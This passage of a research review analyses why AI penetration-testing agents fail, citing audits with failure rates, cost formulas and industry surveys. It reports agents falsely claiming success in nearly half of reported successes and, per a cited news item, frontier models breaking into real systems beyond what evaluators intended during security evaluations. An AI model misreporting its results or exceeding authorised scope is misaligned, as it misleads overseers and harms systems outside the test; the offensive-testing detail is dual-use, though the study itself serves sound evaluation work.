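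Shen and colleagues described a misdiagnosis of this kind in an early system that ran on models from 2024 or earlier. When the system's execution agent wrote a wrong command or supplied wrong inputs, it sometimes treated the failure as a bug in the exploit and tried to repair code that already worked. The developers set the temperature to zero, limited the number of attempts, and told the agent to stop if it saw the same error again. They also kept several exploits for many of the vulnerabilities so that the agent could switch to another. They don't report how often the misdiagnosis occurred.

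Missing prerequisites caused other failures in the same system. One exploit for a file-sharing service required the attacker to already have a username and password. Another required the user to upload a file by hand through a web page. Getting the same exploit from a different repository would not have removed either obstacle.

After a failure, a separate reviewing agent in MazeRunner decides whether the whole approach was wrong, the execution was faulty, or a prerequisite was missing. It also checks the output for new information, because even a failed attack may reveal a username or a file location.

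### Justified and unproductive changes of source

The MazeRunner paper describes a run on a Hack The Box machine called Interpreter, in which the agent downloaded an exploit script that turned out to be faulty. Instead of running it again, the agent switched to Metasploit, a testing framework with a large library of ready-made exploits, and gained access as an ordinary user. The switch was justified because the fault lay in the script. The agent also kept everything it had learned about the target.

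An unproductive switch would look much the same in a list of commands. If the downloaded script had been sound but the agent had given it the wrong address, Metasploit and a third exploit from a code repository would also have failed with that address. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to establish why the previous attempt failed and whether the new source could have made a difference.

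The Interpreter run is an example of a good switch, but it doesn't show that MazeRunner makes more of them than other agents. A person helped to crack a password later in the run, and the developers excluded it from their formal results. They contrast it with runs in which Claude Code and PentestGPT v2 repeated failed logins, probed unrelated services, or stopped after a tool failed. In the formal tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, Claude Code and MazeRunner both completed 8 of 14 subtasks on this machine and gained ordinary user access.

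A search found no direct measurements of source switching. Milner and colleagues count the techniques that agents use, but they don't measure how often an agent switches exploit sources after a failure or whether switching helps. Yu and colleagues have no label for source switching. Path drift may include some needless switches, but an agent can also switch sources repeatedly while pursuing the right vulnerability. It is therefore unknown how common unproductive switching is and how often it prevents an agent from succeeding.

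### From a known weakness to a working attack

The most common problem Yu and colleagues found in their audit was that the system failed to construct a working procedure, which happened in 80.8% of failed runs (235 of 291). The system might leave out a step, format a request wrongly, or provide no way to return the result.

In one run, PentestAgent attacked the right part of a Confluence server, which hosts a company's internal wiki, but repeatedly sent malformed requests. The server returned either nothing or a redirect to the login page. Neither response showed what was wrong with the requests, and an agent could easily conclude from the login page that it needed an account.

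A construction failure was not always a run's main obstacle. Only 102 failed runs met their main obstacle while triggering the exploit, so at least 133 of the 235 runs with a construction failure met theirs in another phase. The annotators also agreed less about construction failures than about most causes, with a kappa of 0.59 on the first 60 traces.

Another cause of failure is tool misuse, which appeared in 39.9% of failed runs. EnIGMA, for example, installed a suitable programming library and then wrote a script that crashed immediately because it called a function the library doesn't contain. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that uses Metasploit. In early runs, the system invented names for exploits, most often in the exploitation stage.

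Wrong assumptions about the available software were more common, at 56.4%. In one run, PentestAgent tried to process the target's response with a program that was not installed on its own machine. The resulting error did not show whether the attack had worked. An agent that mistakes this kind of error for a response from the target may discard a working exploit.

The rates differ considerably between systems. This table combines the results for both backbone models:

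| System | Failed runs | No working procedure | Repeated mistakes within the run | Wrong assumptions about software | Tool misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 101 | 62% | 65% | 28% | 35% |
| PentestAgent | 95 | 91% | 60% | 72% | 34% |
| EnIGMA | 95 | 91% | 75% | 72% | 52% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that PentestGPT had a low rate of wrong assumptions about software partly because it has a human operator. EnIGMA misused its tools most often, even though its developers had designed them for language models. More elaborate tools may give a model more ways to make a mistake.

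Error messages should make some of these faults easier to repair, and in PentestEval, Yang and colleagues separately test how well models use them. The model receives an exploit script and its error message and has to revise the script so that it runs without errors or warnings. This is a lower standard than a successful attack, because a script can run without errors and still have no effect on the target. The agent then has no error message to work from.

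### Repeating what has already failed

In 66.7% of the failed runs (194 of 291), the system repeated an action, assumption or strategy that had failed earlier in the same run. In one trace, EnIGMA tried to edit an exploit script and received a message that the edit had not been applied and that it should not repeat the command. It later tried the same edit again.

Yu and colleagues attribute such repetition to the agent's failure to retain information about what went wrong. MazeRunner's developers instead argue that as failed attempts at one task accumulate in the record, the model focuses more and more on that task and neglects the alternatives. Neither team tested its explanation by changing only what the model could see of its earlier failures.

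The backbone model also affects repetition, but the direction differs between agents. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4.1, the share of failed runs with repetition fell from 76% to 39% for PentestAgent but rose from 52% to 82% for PentestGPT. With the newer model, PentestGPT was much less likely to accept weak evidence as success, so its failed runs may have lasted longer and given it more time to repeat itself.

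Path drift and repetition often occur together. Of the 163 failed runs that drifted, 122 (74.8%) also repeated mistakes. Yu and colleagues call the coupling "particularly strong" and suggest that an agent on an unproductive path tends to keep repeating itself instead of recovering. But repetition was also common in the failed runs that did not drift, appearing in 72 of 128 (56%).

Part of this difference comes from the mix of systems, since EnIGMA had the highest rates of both problems. If drift and repetition were unrelated within each combination of system and model, about 114 runs would still have both, only eight fewer than the actual number. The labels also don't record which problem came first, so an agent may drift and then repeat itself, or exhaust one approach and then drift to another.

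Counts of individual commands give a different picture of wasted effort. MazeRunner's developers classified a command as invalid if it repeated earlier work, contradicted what the agent already knew, caused a tool error, or strayed far from the known solution, among other reasons. Further variations on an exploit also counted as invalid after three failures in a row. Added up across the ten machines, the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 are:

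| System | Commands | Invalid commands | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MazeRunner | 1,809 | 566 | 31% |
| Claude Code | 1,736 | 562 | 32% |
| PentestGPT v2 | 3,243 | 1,086 | 33% |

The three systems wasted almost the same share of their commands, but PentestGPT v2 issued nearly twice as many. With another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the shares varied more, at 27%, 32% and 40%. The limit of three failures is somewhat arbitrary, because a careful tester may need a fourth variation to find the right setting.

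Some measures of recovery can make agents look better than they are. Erdem calculated a self-correction rate, the share of errors after which the model issued a new command. The new command counts whether or not it works, so an agent that moves from one useless command to another scores 1.0. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got this score, which Erdem takes to mean that it never repeated a failed approach. The measure also misses many failures, since it detects errors mainly from timeouts and blocked commands. In eight runs, Gemini stopped after a scan suggested that the target was offline, without trying the setting that would have found it. These runs did not appreciably lower its score.

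Erdem also classified none of the 400 runs as stuck in a loop, but this is due to the scaffold's interventions at least as much as to the models' behavior.

### Commands that stall

A command can also fail without producing an error. It may wait for a password or menu choice that the agent doesn't know to supply. It may keep running until the scaffold stops it. Or it may finish normally but return nothing useful, leaving the agent unsure whether there was nothing to find or the command was wrong. Yu and colleagues' audit doesn't list stalls separately among its nine causes, so its labels can't be used to count the runs that failed this way.

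MazeRunner, one of the scaffolds that address the first two kinds of stall, gives its agent an interactive terminal for tasks such as logging in, so the agent can see and answer prompts. It detects hanging commands by monitoring how long a program has been idle instead of setting a fixed time limit. This lets a slow scan continue while it is still producing output, but silence alone doesn't show whether a program is waiting for input or still working.

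Erdem's scaffold used a fixed limit of 300 seconds per command. Tools took up most of the elapsed time in the experiment, and the model's own processing accounted for relatively little:

| Model | Median share of a run's time spent on the model |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 31.1% |

Qwen's share was highest partly because its runs were short, so less tool time accumulated. A faster model would not have sped up most of these runs much.

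Outside the model's own processing, commands that ran to the 300-second limit took the most time. Agents reached the limit mainly when they tried to copy the online shop's entire database after finding the flaw. GPT-4o-mini did this frequently, and its 100 runs took almost 21 hours, or about 12.5 minutes each. One command that ran to the limit would have used 40% of that average. Qwen's runs averaged about 3.3 minutes, less than the five-minute limit for one command.

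The copying was also unnecessary for the score, because the website counted as exploited once the scanning tool had confirmed the flaw. The timeout therefore wasted only five minutes and one of the agent's 25 turns. The same limit could do more harm if it interrupted a command that the rest of the attack depended on. The agent would then have to work out whether the command was failing or just slow, which it couldn't tell from the timeout message alone.

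## Stopping too early, persisting too long and reporting false success

After each result, an agent has to decide whether to continue on its current attack path, switch to another, or stop. The right choice depends on facts it can't observe directly, such as whether the path would eventually work and whether an easier one exists. An agent on the practice machine described earlier could make the wrong choice in four ways.

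| Error | Example on the practice machine |
|---|---|
| Premature abandonment: leaving an attack path that would have worked | The agent finds the password, enters it wrongly once and never tries it again |
| Premature commitment: pursuing one path at length before checking for easier ones | The agent attacks the website for twenty turns before looking at the file store |
| Persisting too long: staying on a path that can't work | The agent keeps attacking the website after ruling out every plausible weakness |
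| Premature completion: declaring the test finished before meeting its goals | The agent opens a similar file, reports its contents and stops |

An agent that persists longer will abandon fewer workable paths but waste more time on hopeless ones, so a developer who corrects one of these errors can make the other more common.

### Leaving a path that would have worked

Li and colleagues, who built MazeRunner, count a run as premature abandonment if the agent identifies a workable attack path but stops or switches to something else before exploiting the vulnerability. They argue that agents do this because they blame failures on the wrong cause. For example, a login may fail because the agent wrote the command incorrectly, but the agent concludes that the password is wrong and drops the path.

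They looked for this and four other classes of failure in the 56 runs that ended without full control of a machine. One run could belong to several classes. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Failure class | MazeRunner (17 runs) | Claude Code (20 runs) | PentestGPT v2 (19 runs) | Total (56 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning error: follows a wrong or invented path despite having enough evidence, and doesn't recover | 5 | 11 | 13 | 29 |
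| Code or payload failure: an exploit it downloaded or wrote doesn't work | 9 | 5 | 7 | 21 |
| Premature abandonment | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Clue forgetting: loses something it had learned, such as a password | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Information retrieval failure: can't find the information it needs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Premature abandonment appeared in 12 of the 56 failed runs (21%), less than half as many as had planning errors. Nine of the 12 used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three used DeepSeek-V3.2, although each model had 28 of the failed runs. If the models were equally prone to abandonment, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

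These counts show how often agents left workable paths, but they don't test the explanation. Li and colleagues came closer with an experiment on MazeRunner. They removed the agent that diagnoses failures and ran the system on five machines. The share of subtasks it completed fell from 73.5% to 51.5%, and its token use rose by more than 80%. Diagnosing failures clearly helped, but the extra tokens suggest that the weakened system mostly persisted on dead ends, since abandoning paths and stopping would probably have used fewer tokens.

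Agents may also abandon workable paths for reasons other than wrong diagnosis. The developers observe that models favour common attacks, so an agent may leave an unusual but correct lead for a more familiar one. MazeRunner abandoned workable paths in 4 of its 17 failed runs despite having a separate agent to diagnose failures, though some of those runs may have found workable paths that a weaker system would not have reached.

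Li and colleagues also measured how widely each system searched:

Exploration breadth = Σ max(*d*ᵥ − 1, 0)

Here *d*ᵥ is the number of branches the agent opens from decision point *v*, and the sum covers all such points. An agent that follows one straight sequence scores 0, while opening three attacks from the same point adds 2. Claude Code's scores were consistently low, which the developers interpret as a sign that it gave up too early. But a low score can also result from persisting too long, because an agent that repeats a single attack for hours also opens few branches.

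### Committing to one path too soon

Deng and colleagues attributed 16% of their 200 failed traces (about 32) to premature commitment, in which the agent went deep into one attack path without enough reconnaissance and missed easier alternatives. They argue that this happens because agents can't estimate difficulty while they work, so an agent can't tell whether its current path needs three more steps or thirty.

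To examine this behaviour, they compared the original PentestGPT with PentestGPT v2, which estimates the difficulty of each path, on 13 practice machines.

| Average per machine | PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches explored | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Steps before a change of path | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Backtracking rate | 8% | 34% |
| Successful changes of path | 0.4 | 2.6 |

PentestGPT persisted too long on Falafel, one of these machines. It extracted scrambled passwords from the website's database and tried to crack them. After 47 failed attempts, it still had not considered a flaw in how the website compared passwords, which would have let it log in without cracking any. PentestGPT v2 also began by trying to crack the passwords, but repeated failures led it to look for another way in, and it found the flaw.

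Most of the averages describe how the systems searched and don't establish that PentestGPT committed to a path too soon. Spending twelve steps on one path may be sensible in a long attack, and an agent that changed path after every step would explore many branches without accomplishing much. The number of successful changes is more informative. If every branch after the first required one change of path, PentestGPT made about 2.2 changes per machine, of which 18% succeeded, and PentestGPT v2 made about 6.8, of which 38% succeeded. The newer system apparently chose its changes better as well as making more of them, but its better tools and separate memory could also have made the new paths more likely to work.

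### Why correcting one error can worsen another

Suppose an agent tries every attack path *k* times and then drops it. If each attempt on a workable path succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, then

*P*(dropping a workable path) = (1 − *s*)ᵏ

The agent also wastes *k* attempts on every path that can't work. With *s* = 0.3, a limit of three attempts would make it drop 34% of workable paths. Raising the limit to six would reduce this to 12% but double the attempts wasted on each path that can't work.

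Better diagnosis can reduce both errors. If the agent could work out why an attempt failed and correct the fault, *s* might rise to 0.5. With a limit of three attempts, it would then abandon only 12.5% of workable paths, about the same as with six attempts at the lower success rate. Allowing more attempts alone helps much less when the agent repeats the same mistake, because its attempts aren't independent.

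Deng and colleagues measured this trade-off while tuning PentestGPT v2 on 30 traces from older practice machines. The system gives each branch a difficulty score between 0 and 1 and drops the branch if the score exceeds a set limit after a minimum number of attempts.

| Difficulty limit | Minimum attempts | Branches wrongly dropped | Average wasted attempts on hopeless branches | Subtasks completed |
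|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 8.4% | 2.1 | 71.2% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 5.2% | 3.4 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8% | 4.1 | 73.8% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.9% | 5.8 | 73.2% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1.2% | 6.9 | 72.1% |

Every change that reduced the share of wrongly dropped branches increased the number of wasted attempts. Completion was highest in the middle of the range but varied by only 2.6 percentage points, so the exact balance made little difference on these machines.

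A rule for when to give up can work well on average and still fail on a particular machine. PlayerTwo was the only one of the 13 practice machines that PentestGPT v2 could not break into. The attack required exploiting a custom protocol with no public documentation. PentestGPT v2 found the right service but dropped the path after three failed attempts. A limit like this would have spared PentestGPT most of its 47 attempts on Falafel, but on PlayerTwo it made the agent abandon the path it needed. More attempts might not have helped, since Deng and colleagues believe the task needed a new idea. Their difficulty score can't distinguish such a task from one that is merely hard.

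When an agent should leave a path also depends on its alternatives. In the earlier calculation, the agent began 80% sure that a weakness was present, and each exploit had a 30% chance of working if it was. The chance that the next exploit would work is 24% at the start and 17% after three failures. After those failures, the agent should stay if its best alternative has a 10% chance of working for the same effort, but should already have left if that chance is 20%. An agent that commits to a path before doing enough reconnaissance can't make this comparison because it doesn't know its alternatives.

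Stopping too early and persisting too long can produce nearly the same result. Li and colleagues describe Claude Code as prone to stop early and PentestGPT v2, which builds on Claude Code, as prone to continue with redundant work. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code completed 51 of 149 subtasks, and PentestGPT v2 completed 54 using almost twice as many commands. The comparison is slightly uneven because the subtask counts cover only the first 20 million tokens, while the command counts cover the whole run.

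### Who or what ended the run

A run may end early because the agent gave up, or because of its instructions, its scaffold or a fault in an outside service. In Wang and colleagues' tests on 34 security puzzles, each limited to 40 rounds, Claude Code solved none of the 12 hard ones and stopped after an average of 20.5 rounds. Intentest solved nine of those 12, so Claude Code stopped working on at least some solvable puzzles with much of its budget unused.

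However, the researchers had told Claude Code that it could give up after a thorough effort and that some puzzles might have no answer, which may partly explain why it stopped early. Pentest-R1, a system trained on practice exercises with reinforcement learning, used all 40 rounds in every failed run but still solved fewer puzzles than Claude Code (12 versus 14).

Erdem's 400 runs allow a clearer separation, because the logs record how each run ended.

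| How the run ended | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited all three services | 61 | 25 | 85 | 56 |
| Premature completion | 0 | 52 | 0 | 21 |
| Very early exit, within three turns | 0 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Reached the turn limit with the task unfinished | 0 | 3 | 7 | 23 |
| Cut short by the provider's outage | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 173 unsuccessful runs, 101 (58%) ended because the model stopped. Another 33 reached the turn limit, and outages cut short the remaining 39. Only those 101 runs are direct evidence of a model stopping too early.

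Qwen accounts for 72 of them. In 51 of its 52 premature completions, it had already exploited one or two services. Most often, it broke into the file server and declared the test complete without attacking the website or the login service. Erdem counts the 20 very early exits separately because of their length, but Qwen appears to have ended those runs the same way. Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, because Qwen received the full history of each run and its instructions listed every stage.

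As mentioned earlier, Gemini stopped eight runs early after a scan suggested that the target was offline. This is a simple case of the wrong diagnosis that MazeRunner's developers describe, except that Gemini gave up on the whole test instead of one attack path.

GPT-4o-mini sometimes stopped too early and sometimes persisted too long, and it stopped by itself at the right time in only seven of 100 runs. It declared the test complete in 28 runs, but in 21 of these it had not exploited all three services. The other 72 runs reached the turn limit. In 49 of them, the model had already exploited all three services but kept working, and in the other 23 the task was still unfinished.

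Some of that extra work may have been reasonable. The instructions included a stage for further exploration after a break-in, and the model didn't know exactly what would count as success. It also saw only about its five most recent turns, so by the end of a run it may have lost the evidence that it had exploited the website. The 23 unfinished runs are hard to interpret because they ended at the turn limit. Some might have succeeded with a few more turns, while others might have continued without progress.

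The outages show that an outside fault can be mistaken for a model's decision. Erdem's scaffold recorded the provider's overload errors as refusals, and an earlier draft of the paper reported that Claude refused in 42% of runs. Erdem later found in the logs that all 91 recorded refusals contained the same error message. They arrived in about half a second on average, whereas the model's real responses took at least two seconds. No model in the experiment refused the task outright, and Claude never declared a test complete too early.

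### Claimed and valid success

An agent may stop too early because it has wrongly concluded that it succeeded. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, the systems reported success in 132 of 360 runs, but only 69 runs were valid successes, so at least 63 of the reports (48%) were false. Relying on these reports would have given a success rate of 37% instead of 19%.

In some runs where the system falsely claimed success, it had no evidence or mistook an unusual response from the target for proof. In others, it got the requested result by guessing or by an unrelated route, which doesn't show that the designated vulnerability can be exploited.

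The audit also labels traces in which the system applied the wrong success criterion, such as treating an abnormal response or incomplete output as proof. This label applies to 145 of the 291 failed traces (49.8%). If the systems claimed all 69 of their valid successes, only 63 failed runs ended with a claim of success, so at least 82 of the 145 traces contained the error without a false final report.

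This is possible because a system can misjudge one step and then carry on. In one run, PentestGPT with GPT-5.1 tried to make the target run a command and return the output. It received only a server error but later treated the step as complete and continued as if it could run commands on the target. Such a mistake can misdirect the agent's later steps even if it never reports success.

Yu and colleagues found that in 7.9% of failed traces (23 of 291), the system made real progress in exploiting the target but couldn't produce the evidence that the task required. In one case, PentestAgent had to report the number of lines in a file. It ran a command that saved the number on the target, but it couldn't read the number back.

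The distinction affects what the agent should do next. PentestAgent had the right approach and needed another way to retrieve its result. PentestGPT had no confirmed access, so it needed to go back to the exploit. A near miss can also lead to a false claim, so the same trace can have both labels.

Most agents that wrongly judged they had succeeded were not close to success, however. Only 23 runs were nearly finished, so at least 122 of the 145 runs with a wrong success criterion were not. Only 11 of the 291 failed runs met their main obstacle while verifying the result. Better verification would therefore mainly have shown agents that they still had work to do, and would rarely have turned a failure directly into a success.

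The rates differ sharply between systems. This table combines both backbone models:

| System | Failed runs | Wrong success criterion | Nearly finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 101 | 21% | 2% |
| PentestAgent | 95 | 45% | 13% |
| EnIGMA | 95 | 85% | 9% |

EnIGMA's developers built it for security puzzles, where finding a recognisable flag usually shows that the attack worked. That may partly explain why it so often used the wrong success criterion on these tasks, where success could instead depend on a file's contents or a command's output. The annotators agreed moderately well on which traces had this error, with a kappa of 0.64 on the first 60, so chance disagreement can't account for differences this large.

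Changing the backbone model sometimes reduced one error but increased another. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4.1 in PentestGPT, the share of failed runs with a wrong success criterion fell from 32% to 7%, but repeated mistakes became more common. In EnIGMA, repeated mistakes fell from 85% to 65%, while wrong success criteria rose from 81% to 90%. Both rates fell in PentestAgent, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

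Yu and colleagues recommend using a separate check of the target's raw output to decide whether a task is complete, instead of relying on the attacking agent's judgment. This should reduce false claims of success, but a check that is too strict could reject real successes. The agent might then keep attacking a system it has already broken into.

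## What the failures do to reliability and cost

These failures make a penetration-testing agent succeed less often, and they make each real success cost more than a single run. Running the agent again helps, but usually by less than its average success rate suggests.

### One attempt and three attempts

Researchers often report two success rates. Pass@1 is the share of runs that succeed, and Pass@3 is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in three runs. Yu and colleagues calculated both for their six combinations of system and backbone model, counting only valid successes. Each combination attempted each of 20 tasks three times, for a total of 60 runs per combination.

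| System and model | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass@3 if all tasks were equally hard | Runs per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, GPT-4.1 | 6.7% (4 runs) | 15% (3 tasks) | 19% | 15.0 |
| PentestGPT, GPT-5.1 | 25.0% (15 runs) | 35% (7 tasks) | 58% | 4.0 |
| PentestAgent, GPT-4.1 | 10.0% (6 runs) | 25% (5 tasks) | 27% | 10.0 |
| PentestAgent, GPT-5.1 | 31.7% (19 runs) | 50% (10 tasks) | 68% | 3.2 |
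| EnIGMA, GPT-4.1 | 21.7% (13 runs) | 45% (9 tasks) | 52% | 4.6 |
| EnIGMA, GPT-5.1 | 20.0% (12 runs) | 45% (9 tasks) | 49% | 5.0 |

The column for equally hard tasks is an illustration, not a result of the audit. It assumes that every attempt at every task has the same chance of success, *p*, and that the attempts are independent:

Pass@3 = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

For PentestAgent with GPT-5.1, *p* is 0.317, so the formula gives 1 − 0.683³, or about 68% of the 20 tasks. That is 13 or 14 tasks, but the system solved ten.

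Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the 19 successes had fallen at random among the 60 runs, they would have covered ten tasks or fewer only about 0.3% of the time. The system probably solves some tasks fairly often and fails at others almost every time. If it could never solve half of the tasks and succeeded in 63.3% of its runs on the other half, its Pass@1 would still be 31.7%, but its Pass@3 would be 47.5%, close to the real figure. More attempts could raise that to at most 50%, whereas ten attempts would solve 98% of the tasks if all were equally hard.

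Any mixture of easy and hard tasks has this effect to some degree, because a repeat success on an easy task raises Pass@1 but not Pass@3. Nine of PentestAgent's 19 successes were such repeats.

The gap is even larger for PentestGPT with GPT-5.1, whose 15 successes covered only seven tasks. EnIGMA with GPT-4.1 had 13 successes across nine tasks. PentestGPT therefore has the higher Pass@1 but the lower Pass@3. EnIGMA's gap is small with both models. It solved nine tasks where the formula predicts about ten, a difference that chance could easily produce.

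EnIGMA's progress also varied more between rounds than PentestGPT's. Yu and colleagues calculated each system's average Effective Progress, the share of milestones completed, for each of the three rounds of 20 tasks. The standard deviation between rounds was about 0.03 for PentestGPT with either model, but 0.149 for EnIGMA with GPT-4.1, around a mean of 0.444. A researcher who ran only one round could have found an average near 0.3, well below every other system's mean, or near 0.6, level with the best.

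Pass@3 also depends on someone being able to tell which of the three attempts succeeded. Yu and colleagues could do this because they had set the tasks and knew what counted as evidence of success. A tester working on a client's network has no predefined answers to check against, so verifying the attempts adds to the cost of the test.

### Cost per valid success

The cost per valid success is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of valid successes. One way to write it is

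*C* = [*N*(*m* + *e*) + *Kh*] / *S*

*N* is the number of runs, including failed ones. For each run, *m* is the average price of using the model and *e* is the cost that depends on elapsed time, such as machine rental and any staff supervision. *K* is the number of results that a person checks, *h* is the cost of each check, and *S* is the number of valid successes.

The example below uses counts from the whole audit: 360 runs, 132 reported successes and 69 valid ones. The prices are invented. Each run costs 2 dollars in model use and 2 dollars in elapsed time, and each check costs 40 dollars for half an hour of a specialist's time.

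| Costs included | Cost per success |
|---|---|
| Model use in one run | $2 |
| Model use and time for all runs, accepting every reported success | $11 |
| The same costs, counting only valid successes | $21 |
| The same, plus checks of the 132 reported successes | $97 |
| The same, but with checks of all 360 runs | $230 |

At these prices, checking makes up 79% of the 97 dollars. Halving the model's price would save only 5 dollars per valid success, while eliminating the 63 false reports would save 37 dollars, assuming the systems reported all of their valid successes.

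The main expense depends on prices. If model use cost 50 dollars per run instead of 2, each valid success would cost 348 dollars. Checking would make up only 22% of that, and failed runs would be the main expense.

An hour of running PentestGPT costs far more than an hour of running an unattended agent, because PentestGPT needs a human operator. Stalled commands lengthen the run in both cases.

The formula gives every valid success equal weight, but a client may not. Clients mainly want to know which weaknesses exist, so a second break-in through the same weakness is worth much less to them than the first. PentestAgent with GPT-5.1 needed 3.2 runs per valid success but 6 runs per distinct task solved.

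Checking also takes up specialists' time, which is in short supply. Happe and Cito cite a 2025 estimate by ISC2, a professional association, that the world lacks 4.7 million cybersecurity specialists. This shortage is one of the main reasons for automating penetration tests, so an agent that needs a specialist to check everything it reports loses part of its advantage.

### Published costs

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, so failed runs added nothing to the cost. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

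Slower runs may have cost more than the 50 dollars, which is not an average. A setup error also gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The figure covers only computing, not the work of building the test and confirming the results.

A comprehensive test by people usually costs 2,500 to 50,000 dollars. The lower figure would pay for 50 runs at 50 dollars each, but it also covers agreeing the rules with the client, judging the findings and writing the report. The comparison suggests that computing is no longer the main cost of a test for a model that rarely fails. Failures could change that, because at the audit's overall success rate of 19%, runs costing 50 dollars each would come to about 261 dollars per valid success before anyone checks the results.

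Older cost figures are mainly of historical interest because models and prices have changed. In their 2025 review, Happe and Cito write that their earlier experiments on a simulated company network compared favourably in cost with human testers, but they also list "substantial monetary and ecological costs" among the obstacles to wider use. Both can be true, since a run may cost less than a person's time and still be expensive to repeat.

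### What unreliability means for an authorised tester

When an agent finds nothing, the system may be secure or the agent may have missed a weakness. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has an exploitable weakness, and the agent finds such a weakness in 31.7% of runs when one exists. After one run that finds nothing, the chance that a weakness exists falls only to 41%.

Two more runs that find nothing would reduce the chance that a weakness is present to 24% if all weaknesses were equally hard to find. If three runs miss half of all weaknesses, as PentestAgent's did in the audit, the chance would still be 33%. It is probably higher for an agent that has to find the weakness itself, because the audit named the vulnerability in advance.

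Security staff report the same problem with automated tools. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the share of organisations relying solely on AI automation for testing had fallen by 20 percentage points, according to a study by Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports similarly low trust and adds that over three quarters of respondents said their AI scanning tools had missed critical flaws. These responses are evidence that missed flaws are a common experience, but they don't show how often any one tool misses them. Cobalt also benefits if customers distrust full automation.

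False findings create extra work because the tester or the client's own staff must investigate each one. In the audit, at least 48% of the reported successes were false, even though every target had a real vulnerability. On real systems the share could be much higher. If only one system in five had an exploitable weakness, and the agent made false reports at the audit's rate of 17.5 per 100 runs whether or not a weakness existed, it would produce about four valid successes per 100 runs, and 82% of its reports would be false.

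Repeating a failed action can do harm as well as waste time. Many organisations lock an account after too many wrong passwords, so an agent that keeps trying a failed login could shut an employee out. A long series of malformed requests might slow down or crash an old server. Yu and colleagues found repeated mistakes in two thirds of failed runs, but their audit doesn't measure how often agents would disrupt a live network. Their targets were isolated practice systems, and none of their nine causes of failure covers damage to the target.

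Agents can also affect systems outside the test. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed login details. These models were capable but did something their evaluators had not intended, so a higher success rate would not solve this problem and might make it worse.

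### How testing firms use AI

Testing firms have adopted AI widely but rarely let it attack systems on its own. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by CREST, a professional body for security-testing firms. The report covers threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the methods of attackers who could plausibly target the client. It draws on responses from 26 providers and on two industry roundtables, and focuses on financial services.

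Of these providers, 81% had moved beyond experimenting with AI. They used it most often for reporting and assessment, followed by reconnaissance and preparation. 65% expected that, over the next 12 months, AI would support at least 40% of their tasks in this kind of testing.

Eleven regulated providers reported how much authority they give AI to carry out tests. None allowed it to perform testing activities autonomously, although one commercial provider did. In the survey as a whole, 62% of respondents thought autonomous testing actions required the client's explicit approval.

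Unreliability is only one possible reason for this caution. 68% of respondents placed scope and operational control among their top three risks in delivering a test, and the same share placed client data and confidentiality there. Even an agent that never made a mistake would raise confidentiality concerns if it sent a bank's data to an outside AI service. About 92% of respondents said that sending client data to such a service required the client's explicit approval.

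Human supervision can also affect the test itself. CREST notes that waiting for a person to approve each action may slow a simulated attack. The client's defenders then have more time to notice and respond than a real attacker would give them, so the test may make them look better than they are. CREST recommends recording such changes and considering how they affect the conclusions.

The providers expect checking to remain a large part of the work. According to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *資安滲透測試大舉導入AI* (2026), 92% of them regard validating AI's technical output as an essential skill for the coming year, and 88% expect to need more testers with AI expertise. In the same article, CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, says that an attack can look realistic without reflecting a real threat or providing credible assurance. In a separate post, CREST predicts that firms will have to show what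 they use AI for, how people check it and how the findings stand up to scrutiny.

With 26 respondents, each firm accounts for about four percentage points, so small differences mean little. The firms also sell human expertise, so they have a commercial reason to call it essential. Their answers are good evidence of their current practice, but they don't measure how often agents fail in client work.

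### Why a low success rate is not a low risk

Criminals who use agents face the same failures. At a success rate of 19%, an attacker would need to pay for about five runs for each success, and would also waste time on false reports of access. Repeated scans and failed logins leave records that defenders may notice if they are monitoring them. AISI's tests had no defenders, so the results can't show how much this risk of detection matters.

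A low success rate handicaps a penetration tester more than it handicaps a criminal. The tester has to find the weaknesses of one particular client, while a criminal may profit from breaking into any of a thousand organisations. If an attack has a 1% chance of working against each of them, it will succeed against ten on average, and almost certainly against at least one.

These risks probably differ between organisations. In the audit, the agents solved some tasks repeatedly and never solved others. If organisations vary in the same way, an attack on a well-maintained network may succeed much less often than the average success rate implies, and an attack on one with an old, exposed vulnerability may succeed much more often.

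The total number of break-ins also depends on how many attempts attackers can afford. If they spend a budget *B* on runs that cost *c* each and succeed with probability *p*, the expected number of successes is

*B* × *p* / *c*

Halving the cost of a run therefore has the same effect as doubling the success rate. A risk assessment that considers only the success rate would miss the effect of cheaper runs. The formula doesn't account for defenders who notice and stop an attack, or for the effort needed to make use of each break-in.

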